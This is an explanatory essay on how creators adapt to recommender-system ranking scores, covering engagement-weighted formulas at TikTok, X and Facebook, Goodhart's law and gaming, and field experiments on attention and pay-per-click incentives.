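# How content creators adapt to recommender systems, and what this shows about optimizing learned objectives

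## What are creators optimizing when they chase a recommender?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each person sees on a platform, and in what order. TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) use recommender systems for their feeds, and large online shops use them for their product lists. A creator is anyone or anything that makes content a platform may recommend, including individuals, newspapers, political parties and language models. Most creators want an audience, and recommended content now makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on these platforms, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). So creators study the recommender and change their work to suit it. Researchers use the term strategic adaptation for changes that creators make to their work because of how a platform will rank it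 or pay for it.

What they adapt to is a number, the ranking score, by which the recommender sorts items.

### How a feed gets its order

A platform would presumably like to sort items by true value, meaning how much a user would value an item on reflection. It can't observe that, but it can observe engagement, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, and shares. Platforms therefore train models on past engagement to predict what each user would do if shown a given item.

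In one classic design, matrix factorization, the model gives every user a list of numbers *p* and every item a list *q*, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The prediction is the inner product *p · q*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until these products fit the recorded behavior. One entry may come to track something like comedy versus drama, though no one specifies this in advance. Current systems, as De Pasquale and colleagues describe them, keep this structure but compute the lists with neural networks, which also take in features of the item itself. Creators can therefore change *q* with a new title or topic, but they can't change *p*.

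People do many things with a post, so platforms predict several behaviors and combine them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of academics and platform staff, reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a linear combination of engagement predictions. The formula is score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … , where each *p* is now a predicted behavior and each *w* is the weight the platform puts on it. A full system often has hundreds of further terms. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of code that X published in August 2026, gives some examples. X starts from a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625.

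The best-known version of the formula is TikTok's. In 2021 Ben Smith of the *New York Times* obtained an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". According to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*, the company confirmed that it was genuine and described it as an explanation for nontechnical employees. For each video, the formula multiplies the predicted chance of a like by the value of a like, the predicted chance of a comment by the value of a comment, the expected playing time by the value of playing time, and the chance that the user plays the video at all by the value of a play. It then adds the results, and the user gets the videos with the highest totals. The *Times* report left the "values" undefined; *What Makes TikTok Tick* reads them as how much the company values each behavior, which makes them weights. The document called the equation "highly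 simplified", according to Gizmodo Australia. The computer scientist Julian McAuley, who reviewed it for the *Times*, called the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021).

### Two videos and a new title

Suppose a platform uses TikTok's formula with a weight of 1 on a play, 5 on a like, 10 on a comment and 0.1 on each second of playing time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Ana and Tom each post a video on straightening a bent bicycle wheel. Users would on reflection prefer Ana's video, which is careful, to Tom's, which skips a step. The last column of the table shows Tom's video with a new title.

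| Prediction for a typical user | Weight | Ana | Tom | Tom, new title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a play | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a like | 5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Expected playing time, in seconds | 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 12.5 |
| **Score** | | **1.90** | **1.25** | **2.20** |

At first the feed correctly ranks Ana, who scores 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.90, above Tom, who scores 1.25. Then Tom changes the title of his video from "How to straighten a wheel" to "You are ruining your bike and don't know it", leaving the video itself the same. More people press play. The extra viewers leave after 15 seconds on average, while the old ones stayed for 40, but an additional three users in ten watching for 15 seconds adds 4.5 seconds to the expected playing time. A few people also complain in the comments, and these count towards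 the score like any other comments. Tom now scores 2.20 and ranks above Ana.

Nearly half of Tom's gain comes from playing time, a signal one might have expected to count against bait. The model correctly predicts that people press play more often on the new title, so improving its accuracy would not put Ana back on top. Raising the weight on a like from 5 to 20 would put her ahead, 2.80 to 2.65.

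The score combines predictions, which models learn from data, with weights, which people usually choose. Employees pick the weights using A/B tests (experiments that give random groups of users different versions), user surveys and their own judgment, according to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023). Some researchers have tried to learn the weights from data too. Platforms also want to know which weights keep users coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. The whole score is a learned objective, meaning a target for optimization that is estimated at least partly from data.

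X often changes the weights in its recommender. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the code Twitter released in 2023 didn't include the weights, because the company adjusted them so frequently that it stored them elsewhere. The weights Twitter published separately were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, and researchers still use them in simulations, as in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that by August 2026 a reply had dropped to 5, while copying a post's link was at 20 and a like was still at 0.5. In December, Mick, an X user who reads every release of the code, put a like at 0.708 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. By then, the penalty on a predicted "not interested" had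 risen from 43.2 to 55.72 in four steps since August.

JOPR explains that X's weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, and that the formula contains no count of likes or reports. Reports are rare, so their probability needs a large multiplier to affect the total. Some people divided the weight on a report, −234, by the weight on a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

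Creators mostly can't see what they are chasing. Twitter kept its trained models private to protect users' data, and one researcher told Engadget that much of a later release was "not actionable" for creators (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*). But creators can see how widely each post is seen, experiment, and take advice. Hutchinson's article presented the August weights as posting strategies about a week after X released them.

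### Once round the loop

After the video moves up, Tom notices the extra views and writes his next title the same way. Ana may notice too. Users then see more titles like this, and the platform logs their reactions and retrains its models on them. The new models rank the next batch of videos, and the cycle repeats.

Retraining can strengthen or weaken the advantage of alarming titles. If users keep playing these videos, the model learns that alarming titles get plays and predicts more plays for the next one, even from a creator with little history. If users tire of them, the model learns that such titles are associated with short visits, and the advantage shrinks. In both cases the logs are skewed, because users can react only to what the recommender showed them. Ana's plainly titled video is now further down the feed, so it generates less evidence in its favor.

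*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2024) describes this loop with a set of linked equations. A creator has an internal state *x*, which holds decisions about what to make and whether to take part. The next state is *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), where *u* is the input from the recommender and *w* here stands for outside disturbances. What the creator uploads is *g*(*x*, *u*, *w*). The recommender has its own *f* and *g*, and each side's output is the other's input. The notation is too general to yield predictions until someone specifies *f*, but it helps show what ordinary designs leave out. Most simulators that engineers use to train recommenders have no *f* for creators, so the stock of content stays the same whatever the recommender does.

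Creators decide whether to take part as well as how to write, so the pool of content can change in three ways: existing creators adapt, some leave or post less, and new ones enter. Suppose six of twelve creators write bait titles. The share of bait rises from a half to two thirds if two of the careful creators switch to bait, if three of them quit, or if six new bait writers join. Only in the first case has anybody changed how they write. A researcher who looked only at the average title could not distinguish these cases without following the same accounts over time and counting arrivals and departures. The difference also matters to a platform, since a change to the recommender's weights that persuades the two who switched to return to careful titles may not bring back the three who left.

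Recommenders directly affect which creators join a platform and which leave. Early engagement brings promotion, which brings more engagement, and De Pasquale and colleagues link this rich-get-richer pattern to new creators' difficulty finding an audience. X counteracts it by occasionally moving a small account's post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. New creators aren't always welcome, though. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for groups such as Christians and African Americans. Cunningham and colleagues report that these administrators mainly copied content that already had high engagement. Most were probably newcomers attracted by the ranking rather than existing page owners who had changed their habits.

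### Gaming and proxy drift

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what one wants. Engagement is a proxy for true value, and it is imperfect even before creators try to increase it. A study of X's feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that ranking by engagement showed people more of what angers them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

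Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Two narrower terms are useful for recommenders. Gaming is effort that raises the ranking score without raising true value, and Tom's title is a pure case. Proxy drift occurs when responses to a proxy weaken its link to true value over time. Because a proxy can also be poor from the start, showing drift requires measuring that link before and after creators respond.

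Milli and colleagues model the prediction for each behavior as *y* = *v* + *b* + *ξ* + *e*, where *v* is the item's true value, *b* is the user's particular leaning toward that behavior on that item, *ξ* is estimation error and *e* is gaming, the effort the creator puts into manipulating the behavior. Gaming distorts the ranking when some creators game more, or better, than others. Even a large *e* can leave the order unchanged if creators game equally well. If Ana answers with an equally effective title and gains the same 0.95 points, she is back in first place, and neither creator has gained from the effort.

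X appears to be trying to address this problem for replies. Its code now contains labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X says the ranking ignores predicted replies for posts with the reply label. Mick thinks this rule is live but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. The code also checks for "copy link bait"; the August weights count copying a link 40 times as much as a like. These labels suggest that X's engineers expected or saw a good deal of gaming, though they don't show how much.

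Machine learning researchers have studied such responses mostly as strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favorable prediction from a decision rule. A typical example is a loan applicant who rearranges several debts to pass a credit model. Creators are in a slightly different position because they compete with each other. Only one video can be ranked first, so how much a trick helps depends on what other creators do.

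Creators can also adapt by improving their work. Suppose Tom leaves the title alone and films the missing step. The chance of a like rises from 0.03 to 0.08 and the expected playing time from 8 seconds to 13, which gives a score of 2.00. That is enough to pass Ana's original 1.90, and unlike the title change, it benefits viewers. But filming takes a day and adds 0.75 points, while changing the title took a minute and added 0.95. If likes carried enough weight, filming would add more points than changing the title, though it would still take a day. Much of the dispute over engagement ranking is about how much a creator can gain from better work compared with better bait, and how much time and effort each takes.

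### Many optimizers, one score

Few other settings let outsiders watch so many independent optimizers pursue the same learned objective. Creators experiment and can copy what works for others, so a trick can spread once one creator finds it. Much of this happens in public, where posts are dated and platforms announce some of their changes. Researchers can therefore compare content before and after a change, as they did when Facebook changed its weights in 2018. A similar search happens when a developer trains a language model against a reward model (a model, trained on human judgments, whose output serves as the reward), but outsiders rarely see that training run.

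The view is still partial. Researchers can't observe true value any more than platforms can, so they rely on surveys, quality ratings or fact-checkers' labels. Audiences and the news change at the same time as the weights, which makes their effects hard to separate. Platforms run long-term comparisons between their normal feeds and roughly chronological ones, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that these measure effects on viewers, not creators. Creators also care about more than the score. Some post for money, some for friends and some out of conviction. Experimenters can measure how much creators will change what they post for a little more attention by assigning attention at random.

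## How do creators respond when attention is the reward?

In September 2021, Twitter gave 1.6 million randomly chosen users a bigger audience for two weeks without telling them. It multiplied the ranking score of each of their posts by 16, which moved the posts up other people's feeds. A control group of 3.2 million users, also chosen at random, kept their normal scores.

Boosting a post rewards its creator only indirectly. Likes, replies and retweets come from other users, so a platform that doesn't want to fake them can only show the post to more people and hope they respond. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, report that boosted users received an average of 724 engagements over the two weeks, compared with 269 in the control group. A small number of accounts received most of the increase. The median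 user got 8 engagements in either group, and a user at the 75th percentile got 46 with the boost and 40 without it, so most boosted users probably noticed no difference.

In the two weeks after the boost ended, users from the boosted group spent about six minutes (1%) longer on Twitter than the control group, who averaged 589 minutes. Dividing the six minutes by the 456 extra engagements gives less than a second for each like, reply or retweet. This estimate is fair if the boost changed behavior only through engagement and everyone responds alike. Mummalaneni and colleagues doubted that everyone responds alike, so they used a machine-learning method that lets the effect vary with a user's history. The average rose tenfold, to 8.4 seconds. The estimates probably differ because a few accounts with enormous gains in engagement dominate the simple division, and one more like means little to them.

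Even so, most people barely reacted. The most responsive 1% of users spent an extra 2.4 minutes on Twitter for each engagement they received, compared with about 7 seconds for everyone else, and the estimate was negative for at least a quarter of users. The responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers but visited less regularly, so attention may have the most effect on people who have started to use Twitter less. Users also posted more, by an average of 0.042 tweets per engagement, or about one extra tweet for every 24 engagements.

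Twitter could not get the same effect by boosting everyone, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of posts unchanged. The boost worked because only about 0.8% of active users received it. The experiment also included only people who posted during those two weeks, so it can't show whether attention would lead silent users to start posting.

Smaller experiments had given mixed results. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two, by Restivo and van de Rijt (2014) and Gallus and colleagues (2020), that found no significant effect of peer feedback on later activity, perhaps because their samples were too small. Public recognition from the platform seems to work better. Huang and Narayanan (2020) found that it increased later output on an art-sharing network.

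### A first hit on Reddit

Going viral is a much bigger event than the boost was for most Twitter users. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used records of more than two billion Reddit posts to study what people do after their first viral post. Most Reddit users are anonymous and most earn nothing from the site, so they are less likely to want attention for the sake of money or fame. Srinivasan counted a post as viral if its score (upvotes, Reddit's version of likes, minus downvotes) was in the top fifth of all posts, which takes a score of only 21. For comparison, Srinivasan tracked other users before and after a randomly picked post that had not gone viral.

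Before their first hit, users averaged 0.037 posts a day, or about one a month. In the month afterwards they made about three, a rise of 183%. The size of the hit hardly mattered. Srinivasan could not distinguish the effect of 21 to 26 upvotes from that of more than 531. Output therefore rises steeply with attention at first and then flattens, which economists call a concave relationship. If the first few reactions matter most, a platform may get more posts by spreading attention around than by concentrating it, and some models of content volume start from this idea.

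The pattern was much the same on TikTok. Srinivasan followed about nine thousand creators with a total of 750,000 videos and found that their output rose by 190% after a hit. The reward is harder to identify there because successful creators can earn money and a hit may change how the recommender treats their next video.

For both results, something else could have caused both the hit and the extra posts. Srinivasan points out that the increase begins abruptly the day after the hit and then fades, whereas growing skill would produce a steady climb. This is good evidence against skill as the explanation but weaker evidence against enthusiasm, which also comes and goes, and Reddit users had already begun to post slightly more in the two days before their hit.

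Srinivasan therefore ran an experiment that assigned attention at random. A program monitored twelve Reddit forums, including r/Cats and r/AskReddit, and randomly picked 2% of the new posts. About a thousand bot accounts then added three or six short, friendly comments to each of these posts, six thousand comments in total, all written by the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. Srinivasan tracked what 90,000 users did next. Three comments led people to post about 15% more over the following week, but six had no effect.

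The most likely explanation for the second result is that six comments looked suspicious. Other users downvoted them more often and were 61% more likely to accuse the commenter of being a bot, although such accusations were rare in both groups. When Srinivasan split the treated posts by how many downvotes the comments received, well-received comments increased posting and badly received ones reduced it. But Srinivasan chose this split after seeing the data, and the split isn't random. A post that attracts hostile readers may discourage its author for other reasons. The experiment used two doses to test whether the curve flattens. With the larger dose spoiled, the only evidence for flattening comes from the viral posts.

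Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, accepts that attention makes people post more but considers the percentages nearly meaningless. Munger argues that a post is not a stable unit the way a dollar is, and that platforms change so fast that an estimate from one year may not hold in the next. "Who cares if it's 183% or 147%?!" Munger asks. This is a good reason not to apply the 183% figure to another platform or year. It is a weaker reason to doubt the shape of the curve, since Srinivasan found the flattening on two very different platforms. Munger also describes influencers as puppets whose viewers pull the strings. That may be true of a livestreamer who reads comments all day, but it doesn't fit the typical Twitter user in the boost experiment, who hardly responded.

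### Small creators and stars

In March 2022 a large short-video platform in Asia changed its recommender for two weeks to give more weight to videos by creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators on the platform. Hu, Huang and Zhang report in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* that the 480,048 creators who got the extra weight received 266% more exposure than a control group, made 5.87% more videos and gained followers almost four times as fast. The effect on output was larger for creators who were already more popular.

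Exposure rose to more than three and a half times its usual level, and output rose by 6%. Each 1% of extra exposure led to roughly 0.04% more videos, an elasticity of 0.04. The effect was similar in size in a Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues (2016), where Srinivasan reports that 10% more feedback led to 0.7% more new posts, an elasticity of 0.07. Both elasticities are far below what Srinivasan found after a first hit on Reddit. This may be partly because a hit is rare and exciting, and partly because the Reddit estimate still includes some of the enthusiasm that led to the hit.

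Hu and colleagues found no loss of quality in the extra videos. Srinivasan found no loss in the extra Reddit posts and a slight improvement on TikTok. These results are only partly reassuring, because the researchers measure quality largely by how audiences react.

Srinivasan uses upvotes and likes per view. Hu and colleagues compare small creators with bigger ones by the share of viewers who watch at least 90% of a video. A ranking score rewards signals like these, so they would have gone up if creators had learned to make better bait.

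In December 2022, the same platform also hid half of small creators' videos from 4.5 million people to test how those videos affect viewing. These people watched for 0.33% longer than a control group. But the most active viewers, who make up less than 2% of viewers and 42% of watching time, watched slightly less, apparently because they like variety. A platform that promotes small creators may therefore get more videos but slightly less viewing time.

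What creators watch can affect what they make. For eight days in January 2021, another large video platform stopped recommending some of its stars to a tenth of its users. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found that these users watched 1.34% less than a control group and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their own videos got no more engagement than before, so a bigger reward can't explain the increase. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a feed full of stars makes the competition look too strong. It may also be that people who watch less have more time to film. The researchers' model of users' choices allows for both explanations, but the experiment alone doesn't separate them.

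### Paying Kenyan writers by the click

On Twitter, on Reddit and in the test with small creators, creators got extra attention regardless of what they had made. But for Tom, who retitled his video on bicycle wheels, some choices bring more viewers than others. To learn how that changes what creators make, an experimenter has to base the reward on how many people each work attracts.

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a Kenyan news website that bought articles from freelance writers. The writers chose their own subjects, and editors checked each article against a minimum standard before publishing it. From September 2017 to January 2018, 72 writers stayed on the usual flat rate of 100 shillings (about $0.96) per article, while 74 moved to a contract that paid by pageviews. Nobody told the writers that this was an experiment.

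The new contract paid nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views. Between 400 and 800 views it paid 125 shillings per thousand, and beyond 800 it paid only 12 per thousand. An article with 800 views therefore earned 100 shillings, and one with 5,000 earned about 150. The firm chose these rates so that expected earnings would match the flat rate, but based on past figures, 27% of articles would have earned nothing.

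Under the click contract, views per article rose by 3,925, compared with a control-group average of 1,320. (Balbuzanov and colleagues call this a tripling.) Writers also published 74% fewer articles. An average writer's daily views still roughly doubled, but daily earnings fell by 49%. Views rose this much even though the contract hardly paid for them above 800. A writer can't aim for exactly 800 views, and the surest way to avoid a zero was probably to pick subjects with a very large audience.

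Balbuzanov and colleagues explain the fall in output with a model of risk. A writer chooses the number of articles, *n*, and the effort to put into each, *e*. An article then gets *e* views plus a random number with mean *m* and variance *σ*². If the pay is *β* per view, the writer does best by choosing

*e* = *β* / (2*c*₁)

*n* = (*β* / 2*c*₂) × (*β* / 4*c*₁ + *m* − *ρβσ*² / 2), or zero if this is negative.

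Here *c*₁ is the cost of effort, *c*₂ is the cost of writing more articles, and *ρ* measures how much the writer dislikes risk. Since *ρ* appears only in the second formula, cautious writers should publish less than bold ones under the click contract but try just as hard on each article. In line with this, output fell sharply among writers who had described themselves as cautious and hardly at all among those who liked risk, and the gain in views per article didn't depend on attitudes to risk. But only 58.5% of the writers had answered the question about risk.

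Results from a third group of 71 writers, who could choose between the two contracts, suggest that risk may explain less of the fall in output than it first appears. Fewer than a third of them chose pay per click, yet the group's output still fell by 0.35 articles a day, compared with 0.46 for writers the firm assigned to that contract. If only the writers who chose pay per click had cut back, and by the same 0.46, the group's output would have fallen by about 0.14. Perhaps some writers disliked having to make a permanent choice before they could submit anything, or took the new contracts as a reason to leave. A similar reaction could account for part of the 74%.

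The writers who continued changed their subjects. The share of articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, from a control-group average of 35%. The share of national stories rose by 19 points, at the expense of the local stories the website had set out to provide. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017 and a rerun in October, so political articles were unusually likely to attract readers.

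These shares can mislead because writers on the click contract also published far less. A writer on the flat rate published about 0.62 articles a day, 0.22 of them political, while a writer on the click contract published about 0.16, 0.11 of them political. These figures are rough because the published shares are averages over the days on which a writer published something. Each writer probably produced half as many political stories as before and about a fifth as many local ones. The political share rose because writers cut most of their other coverage.

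Headlines also contained 17% fewer positive words but no more negative ones, and the article text became more negative. A software classifier rated the text as more toxic, but the scores were very low from the start and the increase wasn't statistically significant under stricter tests. Writers reported spending 25% more time on each article, or about eight minutes more. Editors, who didn't know which contract a writer was on, rated the articles for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and these ratings didn't change.

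### Do creators learn what works?

Creators might post more after a success because it feels good, or they might learn from it what to post next. Lindström and colleagues (2021), whom Srinivasan cites, found that people's posting on Instagram and in a laboratory experiment fits the idea that they value likes, which is some evidence for the first explanation. Learning what to post is harder, because a post's success depends on much more than its content.

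The Kenyan writers were poor at predicting their articles' views. With each submission, they guessed how many views the article would get in its first week. In the control group, the average error was more than 6,000 views, for articles that averaged 1,320, so they must mostly have guessed far too high. Writers on the click contract, who had money at stake, got no better at predicting views. Balbuzanov and colleagues also found that the features associated with high views, such as a political subject or a national story, had little relation to the writers' predictions.

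Yet views per article jumped as soon as the new contract began. The gap between the groups would have opened slowly if writers had needed to learn by trial and error what readers clicked on. They seem to have already known that politics attracted readers, even though they couldn't predict how many views any one article would get, and to have written about other things because the flat rate let them. A creator who knows which kinds of work tend to do better can therefore adapt to a ranking score without being able to predict it.

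### Five dollars for a click

The Kenyan editors rated accuracy as one part of an overall mark. A more direct test of accuracy needs source material, so that someone can check each statement against it. For *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to summarize scientific studies on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate for the public. Each writer received a page or two about each of four studies and wrote a headline and a short summary for each, usually for about $20 in total.

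Writers differed in how they could earn a $5 bonus. Some could earn it if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, others if a reader who saw their summary among several chose to read more about that study, and the rest if a reader thought their summary would be among the most shared. Coders who didn't know which bonus a writer had been offered then split the 595 summaries into single statements and compared each statement with the source material. Separate groups of readers saw the summaries and took a test.

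| | Bonus for informing | Bonus for clicks | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Statements not in the source material | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Summaries that describe who or what was studied | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| Summaries that address the reader directly | 15% | 32% | 41% |
| Readers who click to learn more | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Correct answers after reading only the summary | 57% | 52% | 50% |
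| Correct answers overall, including readers who clicked | 62% | 59% | 56% |

The last two columns add Serra-Garcia's estimated effects to the averages in the first. The table leaves out inaccurate statements because their number hardly varied with the bonus, staying between 0.35 and 0.39 per summary. Writers who wanted attention replaced some of the facts with material of their own, such as a remark about why the subject matters to the reader. They also wrote shorter, simpler summaries, and the share with an exclamation mark rose from 5% to about 28%.

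The bonuses for clicks and for sharing both increased clicks, though the gain from the sharing bonus is less certain because it appeared in only one of the two experiments that measured clicks. Readers who clicked received the full source material, so more clicks meant that more readers were well informed. With the bonus for clicks, this didn't make up for the thinner summaries. With the bonus for informing, 20% of readers clicked and then got 82% of the answers right, while the other 80% got 57% right, which makes 62% overall. With the bonus for clicks, 25% clicked and got 83% right, but the other 75% got only about 52%, which makes 59%. The click rate would have had to reach about 33% to match the overall score under the bonus for informing.

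The loss is small. Readers make more mistakes when they answer from memory, whichever summaries they saw, and the loss from either attention bonus is then about two and a half points. Serra-Garcia is more concerned about what readers who didn't click came to believe. Those who saw summaries written for clicks were somewhat more likely to think that doctors officially recommend things like a rocking bed for better sleep, when the research was only preliminary. The evidence is marginal, and at least half of the readers made the same mistake even with summaries written to inform. Summaries written for sharing were also more likely to contain a conclusion that the research didn't support, such as that readers should change their diet, but this result is also only marginally significant.

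### Omissions and inventions

In both writing experiments, people who wanted attention cut material that didn't attract it. The Kenyan writers dropped local news, and the freelancers dropped details of how the scientists had done their research. The Kenyan headlines also became less positive, as did the freelancers' summaries when the bonus depended on sharing.

The writers mostly avoided the cruder tricks associated with clickbait. The freelancers made no more false statements, and the Kenyan writers put no more negative words in their headlines. But both settings may have discouraged such tricks. Kenyan editors could reject an article, and they insisted that headlines match the text. The freelancers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful, and they were writing about science for $5 more. However, Serra-Garcia compared their headlines with real ones about the same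 studies, and found that only 4% of the real ones were inaccurate, even on Twitter. People who write about politics, or who earn their living from a large following, may be less scrupulous.

Checking items one at a time also makes omissions hard to see. An editor who rates articles individually can give competent pieces about the election and a county hospital the same mark, so the average rating stays the same when the site stops covering the hospital. Similarly, every statement in a summary can pass a check even if the summary leaves out that the study was done on mice. A platform that looks for gaming by inspecting individual posts could miss both kinds of omission.

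Some of this may not count as gaming. During a disputed election, many Kenyans may well have valued another article about politics more than one about their county, and a plainer summary of a study is useful to people who would never have finished the longer one. Views and clicks aren't enough to tell whether this was gaming, and readers weren't asked in either experiment how much they valued what they had read.

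Both experiments also changed the reward for only some of the writers, and in Kenya this affected the rest. As writers on the click contract moved into politics, the control group moved out of it, perhaps because editors often rejected articles that resembled ones already on the site. Balbuzanov and colleagues point out that the 33-point gap in political coverage reflects both movements, so it overstates how far the click contract pushed its own writers. If the website had paid everyone by the click, no one would have been on the flat rate to pick up the local stories, and many more writers would have competed for the same political ones.

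## What happened when platforms changed their ranking or pay rules?

Facebook, YouTube and X have each changed a ranking or pay rule, seen creators respond, and changed the rule again. Platforms usually make such changes for everyone at once. This lets researchers observe how all creators adapt together, but it leaves no unaffected group to show what they would have made otherwise. The best evidence comes from rules that happened to affect some creators but not other, similar ones.

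### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook favored posts that drew likes and clicks in the early 2010s, then promoted professional news media to counter the resulting flood of clickbait. In January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave product teams a new goal of helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

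Facebook was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which staff feared would eventually lead users to leave. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents to describe the point system Facebook adopted. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook measured its success by these points and arranged the feed to produce more of them. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

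In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments. If Facebook counted them all as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Many came from people criticizing BuzzFeed for writing the article, but that didn't change the points. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

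Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

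These statements come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame an algorithm. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender checked the Polish account against public posts, according to a *Washington Post* article in Stars and Stripes (2021). Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well, but afterward negative posts were more likely to be among the most shared. However, one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political arguing took place elsewhere. Negativity probably did bring Polish parties more attention after the change, but the evidence that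 they responded comes mainly from what they told Facebook.

### More politics on Facebook pages

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 Americans which public pages and groups they followed. They took a random tenth of these pages and groups and used a language model to label 187 million of their posts as political or not. To estimate what would have happened without Facebook's January 2018 ranking change, they fitted a statistical model to the earlier years and projected it forward. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a share of 18%, the decade's average, would have risen to about 21% in the first year.

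The number of political posts hardly changed. Suppose the pages would have published 100 posts, 18 of them political. If those 18 stayed and their share rose to 20.8%, the total must have dropped to about 87, and the other posts from 82 to 69. If the estimates are right, the pages must have published less about other things. Zaman and colleagues describe this as Facebook filtering out non-political posts, but their data include everything the pages published, whether or not it reached anyone's feed, so filtering couldn't have lowered the count. The political share of the Kenyan writers' articles rose in a similar way.

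The projection uses overall activity levels as one of its inputs, and the method is valid only if the ranking change didn't affect those inputs. That seems unlikely, because pages cut a sixth of their other posts. Zaman and colleagues also warn that elections, the pandemic and other changes at Facebook overlap with the periods they studied, and they call their results "directional evidence".

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, looked at how audiences responded to the pages of county-level parties in the United States. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared these parties' posts in the first six months of each year:

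| | 2018 | 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11-fold |
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6-fold |

Democratic parties posted more often, so the Republican lead didn't come from posting more. Reuning and colleagues used a model to estimate the date of the break, which came out as fall 2018, several months after Facebook announced its change and close to the November midterm elections. Meta, Facebook's parent company, blamed a divisive election cycle and called the finding "implausible" because the change had reduced public content in feeds. But the researchers found no similar jump on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This makes a purely national cause less likely, though the cause could still be something that mainly stirred Facebook users.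 Shares alone also don't show whether the parties changed what they wrote.

Neither study can separate the effect of the ranking change from the effect of a change in what audiences wanted. In an election season, followers share more political posts and pages publish more of them, even if the ranking stays the same. A ranking that gives more weight to shares would then amplify the extra demand, so part of the effect may come from the two causes combined.

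### Seven years of corrections

Facebook kept adjusting its ranking rules. The table combines dates from Merrill and Oremus's *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Hagey and Horwitz, and Stepanov and Gupta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), a company page that Meta updated until 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | An emoji reaction counts as much as five likes |
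| 2018 | Comments and reshares gain weight; an emoji reaction drops to four likes |
| April 2019 | Facebook introduces a way to demote posts with unusually many angry reactions |
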